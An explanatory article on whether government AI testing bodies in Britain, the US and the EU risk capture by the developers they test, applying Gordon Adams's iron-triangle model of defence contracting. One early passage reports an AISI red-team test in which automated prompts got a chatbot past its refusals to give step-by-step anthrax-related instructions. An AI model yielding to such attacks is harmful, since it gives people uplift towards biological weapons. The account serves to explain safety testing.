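# Iron-triangle capture of government AI testing bodies by the developers they test

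## Government AI testing bodies and the idea of capture

A government AI testing body is a public unit that examines advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. These models are the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The abilities that worry governments most include helping a user make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Safeguards are the measures that should make the model refuse such requests. Britain opened the first testing body in November 2023. The United States and the European Union set up theirs within months, and Japan, Singapore, Canada, France, India and Australia, among others, have since done the same. Most of these bodies cannot require a developer, the company that built a model, to hand it over, so they test what the developer agrees to show them.

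That dependence raises the old question of whether public bodies that deal every day with a single industry come to serve it. Economists and political scientists call this capture. An iron triangle is a larger arrangement in which an agency, the legislators who oversee it and the industry it deals with all benefit from one another. Gordon Adams, an American defence analyst, described one in 1981 among the Pentagon, Congress and the arms makers. Both ideas need some care when applied to AI, because a body that only tests and advises does not control the licences, prices or contracts that industries usually fight over.

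### From access to report

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test that a reporter watched at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026. Four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot, in various ways, for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it produced a list of materials and equipment with step-by-step instructions. When the testers find a weakness like this, they send the result to the developer, which tries to fix it and reports back. AISI also publishes some of its findings. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but held it back from general release, and AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after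 the announcement.

Testers call a structured set of such trials an evaluation. According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, evaluations aim to measure abilities "that may pose risks". Two of the institute's leaders, Ilott and Leung, described the main methods in *Our First Year* (2024). Automated benchmarks run a model through hundreds of questions to gauge its abilities quickly. In red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and probe the model in depth. In human uplift studies, which resemble medical trials, novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task with the model's help, and testers measure whether the help made a difference.

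The two officials stressed that AISI's tests are not "government safety certificates", that the institute never endorses a model as safe, and that it does not publish everything, since results often contain sensitive material. The tests also have technical limits. *Safety first?* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British body, pointed out that small changes to a product can undo its safety features, so a test of one version may reveal little about the version that millions of people later use. It also found that testers usually had to work through the model's programming interface, sending prompts and reading answers, without seeing the training data. It is unclear how far this has changed. The AI Security Institute describes its access to developers' methods as "privileged", but The New York Times reported in 2026 that its researchers receive no information about how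 the top models are trained.

### Three bodies compared

AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It was part of the science and technology department until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up that department and moved the institute to the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). It has the most money for testing of the three bodies, and HM Treasury promised it more that October in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but it still lacks legal powers. Ministers confirmed the same month that AISI was evaluating the newest generation of models. That work began after discussions "with leading AI developers and the US Government", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

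The Biden administration founded the American body as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been the centre's acting head since July (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, put the centre's allocation at about an eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. The centre lacks the protection of its own statute, but a House committee advanced a bill in June that would write it into law and authorise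 its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The EU's AI Office, by contrast, is a regulator that can also test. The OECD's catalogue of national AI policies dates it to a European Commission decision of 24 January 2024. The headline staff number that the Commission gave to a member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*) overstates the Office's capacity to examine advanced models, because it includes units for robotics, health and innovation policy. The two units that matter most here, one for compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models, had 71 people in total in the summer of 2026 and expected about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That may still be too few,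 since the research group Pour Demain judged the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023 | November 2023 (announced) | January 2024 |
| Parent | Cabinet Office | Commerce Department, through NIST | European Commission, in its directorate for communications networks, content and technology |
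| Budget | £66 million a year, with a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | "Tiny", according to ABC News | More than 140, of whom over 40 in the safety unit |
| Legal powers over developers | None | None | Since August 2026: can require information and access, and impose fines |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory where the Office needs it |

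### What counts as capture

The modern theory of capture starts with *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A few companies each stand to gain a great deal from a favourable rule, so they organise and offer politicians votes and money. The cost falls on millions of consumers who each lose too little to notice. Stigler had in mind legally enforced favours such as subsidies, price-fixing and barriers against new competitors. On this account, an agency may have served an industry from its first day, because the industry wanted it for that purpose.

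Stigler's account makes capture easy to allege, because a suspicious observer can treat the industry's approval of an agency's actions as enough evidence. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a stricter standard, because the two thought scholars had been doing this too often. They define capture as regulation that is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to state what the public interest required, show that policy departed from it, and connect the departure to something the industry did. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a new system, from weak capture, where the industry's influence reduces the benefit of regulation but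 the public is still better off than without the agency.

Neither definition quite fits a body like AISI or CAISI, which doesn't regulate anyone. Carpenter and Moss's definition can be adapted by replacing regulation with testing, advice and publication. A testing body is then captured if developers cause a lasting shift in that work from the public's interest to their own. The requirement that developers cause the shift is the hardest to apply. A tester might soften its reports because it fears a developer will withdraw access, even though the developer has made no threat. Whether that meets the test of "intent and action" is open to argument.

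The stricter definition also distinguishes capture from several things that look like it from outside. Suppose a testing body finds that a new model gives novices real help towards a biological weapon, but its public report mentions only "some remaining risk". If an official took money to use that phrase, that would be bribery, a crime in which particular people trade a particular favour, whereas capture can go on for years among officials who obey the law and believe in their work.

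The phrase may also be accurate. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025, according to an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, by a fellow on a Google public policy programme. A mild report after such fixes would reflect honest agreement between tester and developer. Open cooperation is not suspicious in itself either, because testers cannot do their job without industry's knowledge. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to developers, published a chemistry benchmark made in partnership with CAISSI. The benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

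Incompetence in a testing body is hard to distinguish from capture, because both produce reports that are too reassuring. A tester with too little time or skill will usually miss abilities that the model has, so its errors tend to favour the developers rather than fall in both directions. A run of lenient verdicts is therefore poor evidence of capture without some sign of what the developers did to obtain them.

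The softer wording might also have come from a minister or a president's staff. This is executive control, which may serve diplomacy, electoral politics or industrial policy as easily as it serves a company. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Such a move would put the testers closer to the president, but would not by itself show that developers direct them. Executive control and capture can overlap, however. If developers persuaded the White House to tone down a finding, they would have captured the testing body through the White House, and the stricter definition would require evidence of that persuasion.

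### Capture and the iron triangle

In simple capture, an industry gets an agency to serve the industry's interests, and the legislators who oversee the agency may not benefit or even know. Once they find out, they have good reason to act, and they can rewrite the agency's mandate, cut its budget or call its director to a hearing.

An iron triangle removes that remedy because the overseers also benefit from the arrangement. The agency gets money and political protection, the legislators get campaign support or benefits for their districts, and the industry gets the policy it wants. The agency's work is supposed to benefit the general public, but the public is scattered and seldom votes on such matters. The agency therefore looks for a constituency, meaning organised groups that would reward politicians for defending it and punish them for weakening it, and the regulated industry is often the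 best organised group available. Political scientists have called the result a sub-government because a few officials, legislators and companies settle policy in their field largely out of others' sight. Some scholars, however, regard such alliances as a normal product of democracy, in which elected representatives look after the interests of the people who elect them.

Showing that developers influence a testing body is therefore not enough to establish an iron triangle. There must also be legislators who benefit from the arrangement and protect the body in return. The model was based on Washington and fits other capitals less well. In Britain, the prime minister decided which department would house AISI and the chancellor announced its extra funding, so ministers would probably take the place of Congress in a British triangle.

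### Why a tester without powers is worth capturing

Although AISI and CAISI cannot block a release or keep a rival off the market, they can give a developer a judgement it cannot produce itself, one from a body with no model to sell. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, told The New York Times that companies cannot be left "to mark their own homework". A favourable assessment from an outside body is valuable to a developer for the same reason.

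Buyers are one audience for government test results. A joint assessment by the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trails leading US models in cyber capabilities. Nothing suggests that the finding is wrong, but a customer choosing a model for security work could take it as a reason to buy American, so developers on either side of such a comparison could gain or lose sales. Investors also have a financial interest in the results, since a serious flaw can delay a launch or lead to a lawsuit.

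Lawmakers may be the most important audience for evaluations. Ilott and Leung wrote that evaluations give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene", so a developer that would prefer no intervention has a stake in the results. Testing bodies' judgements do enter political debate. At the end of November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could advance faster than human control and called for a G20 agreement in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the warning together with AISI's judgement that current safety methods have "significant limitations". A reassuring judgement would have weakened the prime minister's case. It would also have helped opponents of a stronger regulator, such as the one the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed in July, which could compel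 access and set conditions for release (MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026)).

Developers could gain only so much this way, because a favourable verdict is valuable only while people trust the tester, and a body that praised every model would soon lose that trust. Capture would be more useful to developers if it left the tester strict in most respects but lenient in a few that matter commercially: which risks it examines, when it publishes and what it leaves out. Outsiders would struggle to notice this leniency because AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Many evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2024 that existing tests suited companies better than the public or regulators. They were describing evaluation in general, including developers' own tests, and the institute attributed part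 of the problem to companies' commercial incentives, which favour testing performance and reputational risks.

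## Adams's 1981 study of defence contracting

Adams (1981), in *The Politics of Defense Contracting*, based his case for an iron triangle on the eight most powerful American defence contractors, including Boeing, General Dynamics, Grumman, McDonnell Douglas, Northrop, Rockwell International and United Technologies. Gordon Adams was a political scientist who directed military research at the Council on Economic Priorities, a New York group that investigated the conduct of large companies. He had already written a study of the B-1 bomber and, with Sherri Rosenthal, another on companies' questionable overseas payments. He was a critic of military spending who later helped to oversee it as an associate director of the White House budget office, where he was responsible for national security from 1993 to 1997, according to the Wilson Center's *Gordon Adams*.

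Adams wanted to explain how Washington made weapons policy in the 1960s and 1970s. He profiled each company, listing the government-owned plants it leased and the money spent by its political action committee (PAC), a fund through which a company's staff can give to election campaigns. Among the recipients, he picked out candidates from areas where the company had plants and members of the congressional committees that dealt with defence. The campaign figures came from filings with the Federal Election Commission and covered the three Congresses that sat between 1975 and the start of 1981.

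Adams chose companies that were already powerful, so his figures can show how successful contractors behaved but not whether contractors with fewer connections did worse.

### What Adams measured

Adams started with the contracts. The government was the companies' customer and also owned some of the plants they worked in. The companies had few other buyers, and the Pentagon would have struggled to find another company to finish a half-built aircraft. Each side therefore had good reason to support the other even before any lobbying began.

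Research money tied the contractors and the government together more closely. Over 60% of federal spending on research and development went to defence and aerospace programmes at the Pentagon, NASA and the Department of Energy. Contractors gained access to this money partly by hiring former officials and partly by holding seats on federal advisory committees. Adams also counted 28 contractor directors, 23% of the total, who were advising the federal government or had held posts in it that could bring them useful information.

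The companies also kept offices in Washington, where staff followed bills, procurement decisions, research plans and the work of important members of Congress. These staff could become so central to the flow of information that the Pentagon and Congress communicated through them. Taxpayers paid some of the cost. *The Role of Lobbyists in the Defense Budget and Procurement Process* (Rock 1986), an army officer's essay for the US Army War College, cites a 1977 government audit that found lobbying costs in the accounts of ten large contractors. Rockwell had claimed $17,185 for 100 prints of a film promoting the B-1 bomber. Martin Marietta had claimed $181,000 for building rapport with members of Congress in states where it had offices.

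Contractors' campaign donations were small compared with the contracts at stake. A few years after Adams's figures end, a group that often criticised Pentagon spending examined 19 contractors' PACs that had given to key supporters of the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. Lockheed's PAC gave the most, $586,941 over three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SDI Firms Swell Election Coffers*. The programme had cost $5 billion by then. The sums have since grown. Lockheed Martin's PAC gave about $1.2 million in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to NOTUS's *Defense Contractors Pump Big Money Into Congressional Campaign Accounts Amid Iran War* (2026).

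Contractors regularly hired retired officers and civilian officials, who knew the technology, the procurement system and the people in it. According to Rock, by the mid-1980s about 540 people a year were leaving the Pentagon for industry and about 25 were moving the other way. Congressional staff also moved to contractors. John Stirk, defence adviser to Senator Robert Morgan, took a job with General Dynamics while Congress was debating the company's FB-111 bomber. He continued to advise Morgan, who became a leading advocate of the aircraft.

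Finally, Adams described contractors spending large sums on appeals to employees, shareholders, suppliers and people who lived near the plants, asking them to press Congress and the administration on the company's behalf. Some companies mobilised workers and their families to take the message to Washington. These appeals worked because jobs in particular towns depended on the outcome of disputes over weapons systems.

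This evidence shows that there was contact, money and opportunity, but not that the Pentagon bought a weapon it would otherwise have turned down. To show that, Adams needed to explain why each side would go along with the others.

### How the exchange works

Mitnick, in *Iron Triangles*, explains the exchange through each party's incentives. Legislators want to win re-election, so they seek seats on the committees that oversee their districts' main industries, where they can promote bills that help an industry and stop bills that would hurt it. The agency wants a secure budget. Its performance is hard to measure, so legislators judge it largely by press coverage and by how much the industry complains. Officials learn to keep complaints down and consult the committee informally before they act.

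Mitnick had regulators chiefly in mind, but the same logic applies to an agency that buys things. In defence, the exchange runs in six directions:

| | Gives the Pentagon | Gives the committees | Gives the contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | | Contracts and bases in members' districts, briefings, favours | Contracts, research money, use of government plants, early knowledge of plans |
| Congressional committees | Budgets and lenient oversight | | Money for their weapons, protection from hostile bills |
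| Contractors | Technical knowledge, support for its budget requests, later jobs for its staff | Jobs for voters, campaign money | |

American law restricts lobbying by government departments but exempts contact that a legislator has requested. Each of the armed services has a liaison office that wins votes for its budget. Much of these offices' work is ordinary and necessary, but they have also handed out favours. Rock cited documents showing that the Defense Department spent over $2 million in 1982 entertaining members of Congress, their staff and their spouses.

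Joint research gives the insiders a further advantage because it comes so early. A weapon starts as an idea that officials and company specialists discuss while working on something else. They settle what the weapon should do and which mission it would serve, and the agency pays a company to develop it. Adams argued that they did this long before most members of Congress, let alone the public, heard of the project. By the time the agency asks Congress for production money, the weapon has a sponsor in one of the services and a company team that depends on it. Legislators can still refuse, but they would be cancelling an existing project on the advice of critics who have had months to study it, compared with years for its supporters.

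Rock described much the same sequence but argued from it that contractors have limited influence over Congress. By the time a weapon costs enough for Congress to review it, he wrote, it has already beaten its rivals, and companies can influence little more than the number the government buys. This is also roughly what Adams would predict, since on his account the important choices come earlier, when only the Pentagon and the industry are involved.

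### Sincere belief and the case for disclosure

Adams wrote that the people in the triangle work hard to keep outside views away and in time become "unwitting victims of their own isolation", convinced that they are serving the public as well as themselves. Salisbury's doctoral thesis on the military-industrial complex, *Beyond the Iron Triangle* (2024), quotes the passage as the clearest statement of the model.

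Officials who oversee a technical industry depend on it for information, which the industry presents in a way that supports its case. They meet its executives often and come to regard them as reasonable people with a business to run. Hardly anyone else follows the officials' work, so the respect they get comes mostly from the industry. Mitnick's example of a sincere official is Joseph Eastman, who for years chaired the commission that regulated American railways and road haulage in the 1920s and 1930s. Modern economists concluded that the commission's rules protected railways, trucks and barges from competing with one another. Eastman was devoted to public service and would have taken that conclusion as an insult.

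Capture is harder to prove when officials sincerely believe in what the industry wants. Carpenter and Moss's definition requires intent and action by the industry, and contractors plainly showed both when they paid for lobbyists, films and campaign donations. But an officer might have wanted a new bomber without any lobbying, because of training, loyalty to a service or fear of the Soviet Union. Laws against conflicts of interest do not help much here, because they only stop an official from representing a company before the government, and Adams was also worried about a shared outlook that breaks no law.

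Adams conceded that some closeness between officials and contractors was inevitable and did not always harm the public. The air force can't specify an engine without talking to people who build engines. Rock went further and judged lobbyists useful on balance, because they supply technical information and sometimes introduce competition where there was none. Adams's main complaint was that the arrangement, in words Rock quotes, "excludes outsiders and alternative perspectives".

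Adams therefore recommended changing what contractors must disclose, to curb their political power, and suggested ways to open the triangle to wider scrutiny by Congress and the public. Experience at the time suggests that disclosure helps if somebody enforces it. Contractors used to treat officials to golf, banquets and free flights. Publicity and stricter enforcement seem to have reduced this, and one association that promoted spending on electronic warfare cancelled its annual golf tournament. The duty to report job moves between the Pentagon and industry had less effect. A 1975 study found that about a third of the people required to report had not done so.

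Lobbying costs were harder still to control. In October 1981 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, barred contractors from charging them to the government. A Lockheed executive said he didn't expect the rule to change the company's costs much, and Rock agreed, because officials had no clear definition of lobbying to apply. Disclosure would also do little about appeals to workers and local communities, because contractors wanted everyone to see them.

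### An idea older than the book

Both the phrase "iron triangle" and the idea predate Adams. In 1939 the political scientist Ernest Griffith urged colleagues to study the people who dealt with an issue, whom he called whirlpools, instead of each branch of government in isolation. Twenty-five years later, Douglas Cater described something more durable, which he called a subgovernment, according to the website Profwork's *Iron Triangles*. Stevens, in a textbook chapter on public administration, also traces the concept to Griffith. In 1956 the sociologist C. Wright Mills wrote of a "triangle of power" formed by the government, the corporations and the army.

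The phrase "iron triangle" was in print by 1973. Popik's *Iron Triangle* cites its use in Theodore White's book on the 1972 presidential election. White credited the phrase to political scientists, so it was probably older. His examples were mining, education, highways and oil. Others soon used the term more loosely. In 1988 President Reagan complained of an iron triangle of Congress, interest groups and the news media, which left out both the agency and the industry it deals with. Critics can apply so loose a label to almost any three groups they dislike, which is one reason to test the model on defence before applying it elsewhere.

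### Heclo's issue networks

In one of the best-known criticisms of the iron triangle, published three years before Adams's book, Heclo (1978) called the concept "not so much wrong as it is disastrously incomplete". He pointed out in *Issue Networks and the Executive Establishment* that scholars had derived it largely from early studies of farming, water and public works, each a narrow field in which a few participants shared out money. By the 1970s the federal government was also dealing with welfare, energy, consumer protection and abortion, and Heclo thought it almost impossible to say who was in charge of these.

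He saw issue networks instead, loose groups of people who know and care about a subject. Officials, academics, congressional staff and campaigners constantly join and leave them. Many want a particular policy mainly because they believe in it, and any financial interest comes second. President Carter's energy plan began among experts close to the conservation movement. Economists who had not been consulted demanded changes, and then tax reformers, nuclear specialists and civil rights groups concerned about jobs joined in. With so many groups involved, no small circle could have settled the plan privately.

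If defence worked like that, Adams's model would fail. But Heclo said that the networks lay on top of subgovernments and seeped into them, not that they had replaced them. His example was the Army Corps of Engineers, which had long been a textbook case of a closed alliance over dams and waterways but found itself in a public fight with environmentalists. Defence procurement also looks more like the old fields than the new ones. It has one main buyer, a handful of large sellers and a good deal of secrecy, and companies that build weapons have a direct financial stake in the outcome. Adams's defenders can reasonably say that Heclo identified where the model stops working, and that it still applies to most weapons decisions.

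Despite this secrecy, according to Mitnick, public-interest groups, more demanding courts and occasional presidential intervention broke up many American triangles from the early 1970s. He calls the resulting six-party arrangement a "jelly hexagon", in which the industry may still win but can no longer count on it. Adams's book added to this pressure by giving Congress and the public a source of information about contractors other than the contractors themselves.

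### Whether contracts follow political influence

If legislators and contractors in an iron triangle trade support for money, contracts should go to well-connected companies or to the districts of powerful members. Kenneth Mayer, an American political scientist, examined this in *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991) and found little evidence that political influence decides who wins major contracts. *Weapons Under Fire* (1997) reached a similar view after studying government decisions on a representative sample of major weapons, rather than only well-known episodes involving the B-2 bomber, the Seawolf submarine and the F-22 fighter. It rejected the claim that local spending and misconduct are both pervasive and decisive in these choices.

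Campaign donations are also weaker evidence of influence than they look. Tripathi (2000), in *PAC Contributions and Defense Contracting*, analysed contractors' donations to members of the House of Representatives between 1980 and 1994. The size of the defence budget was a primary factor in how much contractors gave, both across the industry and within individual companies. Companies apparently give more when there is more to win, so donations and military spending rising together would not prove that the donations had raised the spending.

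These findings count against a crude version of the model, in which contractors buy contracts from politicians, but they count less against Adams's own argument. Mayer mainly asked who gets the work, while Adams was at least as interested in which weapons get as far as a contract. Two companies can compete fairly to build a new bomber after both helped persuade the air force that it needed one. Legislators may have more say over whether a programme continues than over who builds it.

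Even so, clear cases of local influence do not always show an iron triangle, in which legislators, manufacturer and agency all want the spending. Rock's best example of spending for the sake of a district was the A-7 attack aircraft, which stayed in the defence budget for years although the air force wanted no more of them. Legislators and a manufacturer had evidently worked together against the agency's wishes.

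A later case came closer to the iron-triangle model. In *The Iron Triangle Manifested*, a National Defense University case study, Punjani applied the model to the air force's attempt between 2001 and 2005 to lease refuelling aircraft from Boeing. The air force, Boeing and several legislators supported the plan, but it collapsed after Senator John McCain investigated it. The alliance existed, but it did not control everyone in Congress who could interfere.

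### Salisbury's objection

Salisbury points out that none of the three corners is a single actor, as the A-7 and the tanker lease both illustrate. The services compete with one another, as do the companies, and a committee may split. She also objects that the triangle leaves out other institutions that matter, above all universities, and cannot represent change in the world around it. She writes that the sides of the triangle are "just as rigid as the corners".

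Salisbury prefers to treat the military-industrial complex as an assemblage, the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's term for a whole whose parts can leave, join or change their relations. She supports this with federal contract data and case studies from three periods. Universities had unusual influence in the 1980s, when the Strategic Defense Initiative ("Star Wars") paid for much early research. A few very large contractors dominated in the 2000s, after the government had encouraged mergers. In the 2010s technology companies rose as the traditional contractors declined. She also doubts that anyone designed the system, because a deliberate plan would hardly have produced so much waste and so many gaps in what the armed forces can do. Adams, by contrast, thought its members built it together and worked to maintain it.

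Salisbury's argument fits the history better, since treating Adams's eight contractors as a fixed group would miss most of what happened next. Yet the exchange he described has outlasted many of the companies. Hartung and Semler find in *Profits of War* that the arms industry still relies on lobbying, campaign donations and the revolving door, and that Pentagon officials now also go to work for venture capital firms that invest in military technology. Salisbury herself names power, money and the revolving door as the three kinds of connection that hold her assemblage together. A defender of Adams could drop the word "iron" and accept that the participants change, while keeping his account of the exchange between them.

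That defence of the iron-triangle model makes it difficult to say what evidence would refute the claim that a triangle exists, because a triangle could gain a fourth member, lose one or have its members oppose one another and still count as one.

### What an iron triangle needs

The way out is to say in advance which features the alliance cannot do without. Sincere belief is not one of them, since it helps an alliance to last but a group of cynics could trade favours just as well. Nor is a plan, because each side may simply be responding to its own incentives. Adams's account, with Mitnick's explanation of the incentives and Heclo's account of where triangles give way to networks, suggests these conditions:

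1. The field is narrow, and the agency, the legislators and the industry each have a direct material interest in it.
2. The agency controls something that the industry wants and cannot easily get elsewhere. In defence this is mainly contracts and research money.
3. The legislators who oversee the agency depend on the industry for votes or campaign money. Jobs in their districts are the most dependable source of votes.
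4. The agency needs those legislators for its budget or its survival, and the industry's praise or complaints affect how they treat it.
5. The agency relies on the industry for technical knowledge and has few independent sources to check it against.
6. The three sides deal with one another repeatedly over years, so that each can reward a favour or punish a refusal. Individual people and companies may change.
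7. Outsiders who could upset the arrangement stay away, lack the necessary information or hear of decisions too late. They include courts, presidents, public-interest groups and legislators from other committees.

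## The argument that developers will capture their testers

People who expect developers to capture AI testing bodies usually start with the testers' dependence on developers for access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that independent evaluation of AI "relies on the goodwill of a small group of high-value frontier companies". Developers hold the models, the data and the logs, so they largely decide what gets tested, who tests it and what the public learns about the results. Kalkar and colleagues think this leaves evaluators open to "industry and ideological capture". They were writing mainly about private organisations that would test AI under a government licence. All four belong to a foundation for independent evaluation, so they have a stake in the subject. Taxpayers fund AISI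 and its American counterpart, which removes their worry about funding, but both bodies still need the developers' consent to get access to models.

Supporters of compulsory testing make the same point about government bodies. *Check Before Launch*, from the centrist American think tank Third Way, warns that under a voluntary scheme "AI labs can walk away at any time", which gives testers a reason to accommodate them.

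### From defence to AI

Neither Kalkar and colleagues nor Third Way set out a full iron triangle. To build one, a proponent has to find something that each party gives the other two:

| | Gives the testing body | Gives the politicians | Gives the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body | | Technical advice, a sign that the government is acting on AI risk | A trusted verdict, expert testing |
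| Politicians | Budgets, a legal basis | | Light rules, protection from stricter local laws |
| Developers | Models, expertise, support for its budget, later jobs for its staff | A national lead in AI, campaign money | |

The field is narrow. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, counts roughly five frontier labs, fewer than the eight contractors in Adams's study. AI policy as a whole is much broader. A specialist interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said AI was "coming for every sector and industry", which sounds more like one of Heclo's issue networks than an iron triangle. The claim is therefore strongest when confined to the testing of advanced models for severe risks, a technical subject that few people follow closely.

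The Pentagon had contracts to offer, whereas a testing body has only its verdict. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, would make that verdict far more valuable to developers. It calls for federal agencies to ban advanced models from government systems unless they have undergone a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer would need the test to sell to the government. Without such a rule, developers can manage without a verdict much more easily than Grumman could have managed without the Pentagon.

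The argument is harder to make for the politicians' corner of the triangle. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation and beating China first. A proponent would say that the two aims fit together, because tests that reassure the public let the government keep promoting the industry. But politicians can want a national industry to succeed without depending on it for re-election. Adams's legislators had factories in their districts, whereas investment in legislators' districts, the nearest equivalent for AI, never came up in the interviews that Wei and colleagues held. Campaign money did come up in the interviews. One expert said that many elected officials had taken notice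 when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund like-minded candidates, and had understood this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

The testing body depends heavily on politicians' support, at least in the United States, where it has no statute of its own. OpenAI has asked Congress to make the body permanent, fund it and have its director report to the commerce secretary or another cabinet-level official. Contractors used to support the Pentagon's budget requests in much the same way.

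The comparison with defence is closest on technical knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists fast innovation, an information gap between industry and regulators, and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely, and gives AI as a prime example. Several experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said developers exploit the information gap by withholding information. One pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, while other companies still released such details.

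Developers and testers also deal with each other repeatedly, since testers need access again for every important new model. A developer who disliked the last report can be slower to grant access next time. But the oldest testing body opened only in 2023, while Adams described habits that had formed over decades.

The last condition is that outsiders stay away. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military using the military's own statistics. A British expert worried that a question in which "many groups in society might have a stake" was turning into a specialist discipline. Outsiders may stay away from debates about test methods, but AI in general gets far more public attention than most weapons programmes did.

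Much of this argument is analogy. Three of its points are facts about testing bodies: there are few developers, the testers depend on them for models and knowledge, and the American body lacks a statute. The claims about what politicians gain and what testers would do in return come from defence or from AI policy in general. The analogy is weakest where Adams's case was strong, on the votes and jobs that tied legislators to contractors.

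### What one developer wants from its tester

OpenAI's proposal is better evidence than any analogy because it describes the tester a developer would like to have. The US testing body would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". The law would set a deadline, and if the testers missed it for lack of staff or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty. Federal law would also override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI suggests temporary "tours of duty" in government for experienced AI researchers to strengthen the testing body's expertise.

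The developer gets a public assessment and one national set of rules, and still decides whether to release. A follower of Adams would recognise this as an iron-triangle bargain. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that such a check constrains developers only to the extent that the testing body can keep up with every release. Developers could therefore gain from a tester that is respected but understaffed. The institute also questioned OpenAI's plan for a new market of private assessors alongside the government body. It thought a government-run system could be faster and more independent because there are so few developers to assess.

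The rest of the document fits the capture argument less well. OpenAI also asks for annual outside audits, whistleblower protection, enforceable penalties and more money from Congress for the testing body. Compulsory evaluation fits the argument least, because it would take away the developer's power to refuse access, which is the main reason to fear capture. The proposal was also public, and any legislator could reject it. It is evidence of what OpenAI wanted in June 2026, but not evidence that a testing body had changed its work to suit the company.

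### Whether safety rules suit the largest companies

In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), whose abstract the Longterm Wiki reproduces, Thomas Metcalf argues more broadly that AI safety rules have "enormous potential" to let powerful organisations enrich themselves unjustly, while accepting that researchers, politicians and the public want such rules. According to the wiki's summary, captured rules could entrench the leading companies and put up barriers that harm smaller developers and the public. The usual reasoning is that compliance has a large fixed cost. A company with thousands of staff can pay for a safety team, outside audits and months of testing, whereas a small rival may give up. Metcalf also reviews proposals for preventing capture and, on the wiki's reading, finds them insufficient.

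Free-market critics of AI regulation often make this argument with the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists", which comes from bans on Sunday alcohol sales in the United States that Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers for profit. The R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, officials should ask "whether that safety regulation is for the benefit of our people" or for the company's. Harrison (2025) quoted the remark with approval in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*.

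A testing body could serve the leading developers by being strict. The former staffer who spoke to Wei and colleagues suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because this costs them little and forces competitors to match it. The same could happen with test methods. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that the evaluation frameworks companies present as safety measures also serve as tools for legal influence. If a testing body adopted a large developer's way of measuring a risk, that developer's models would probably do well on it, and rivals would have to adapt.

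Most of the experts interviewed had the opposite worry, that industry would get rules that were too weak, or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a leading model could cost a billion dollars. The two fears lead to contradictory predictions. Strict testing would confirm the fear that rules will hold back competitors, and lenient testing would confirm the fear that they will be too weak, so someone with both fears could see capture in almost anything a testing body does. An accusation of capture is therefore useful only if critics specify which company gains and how.

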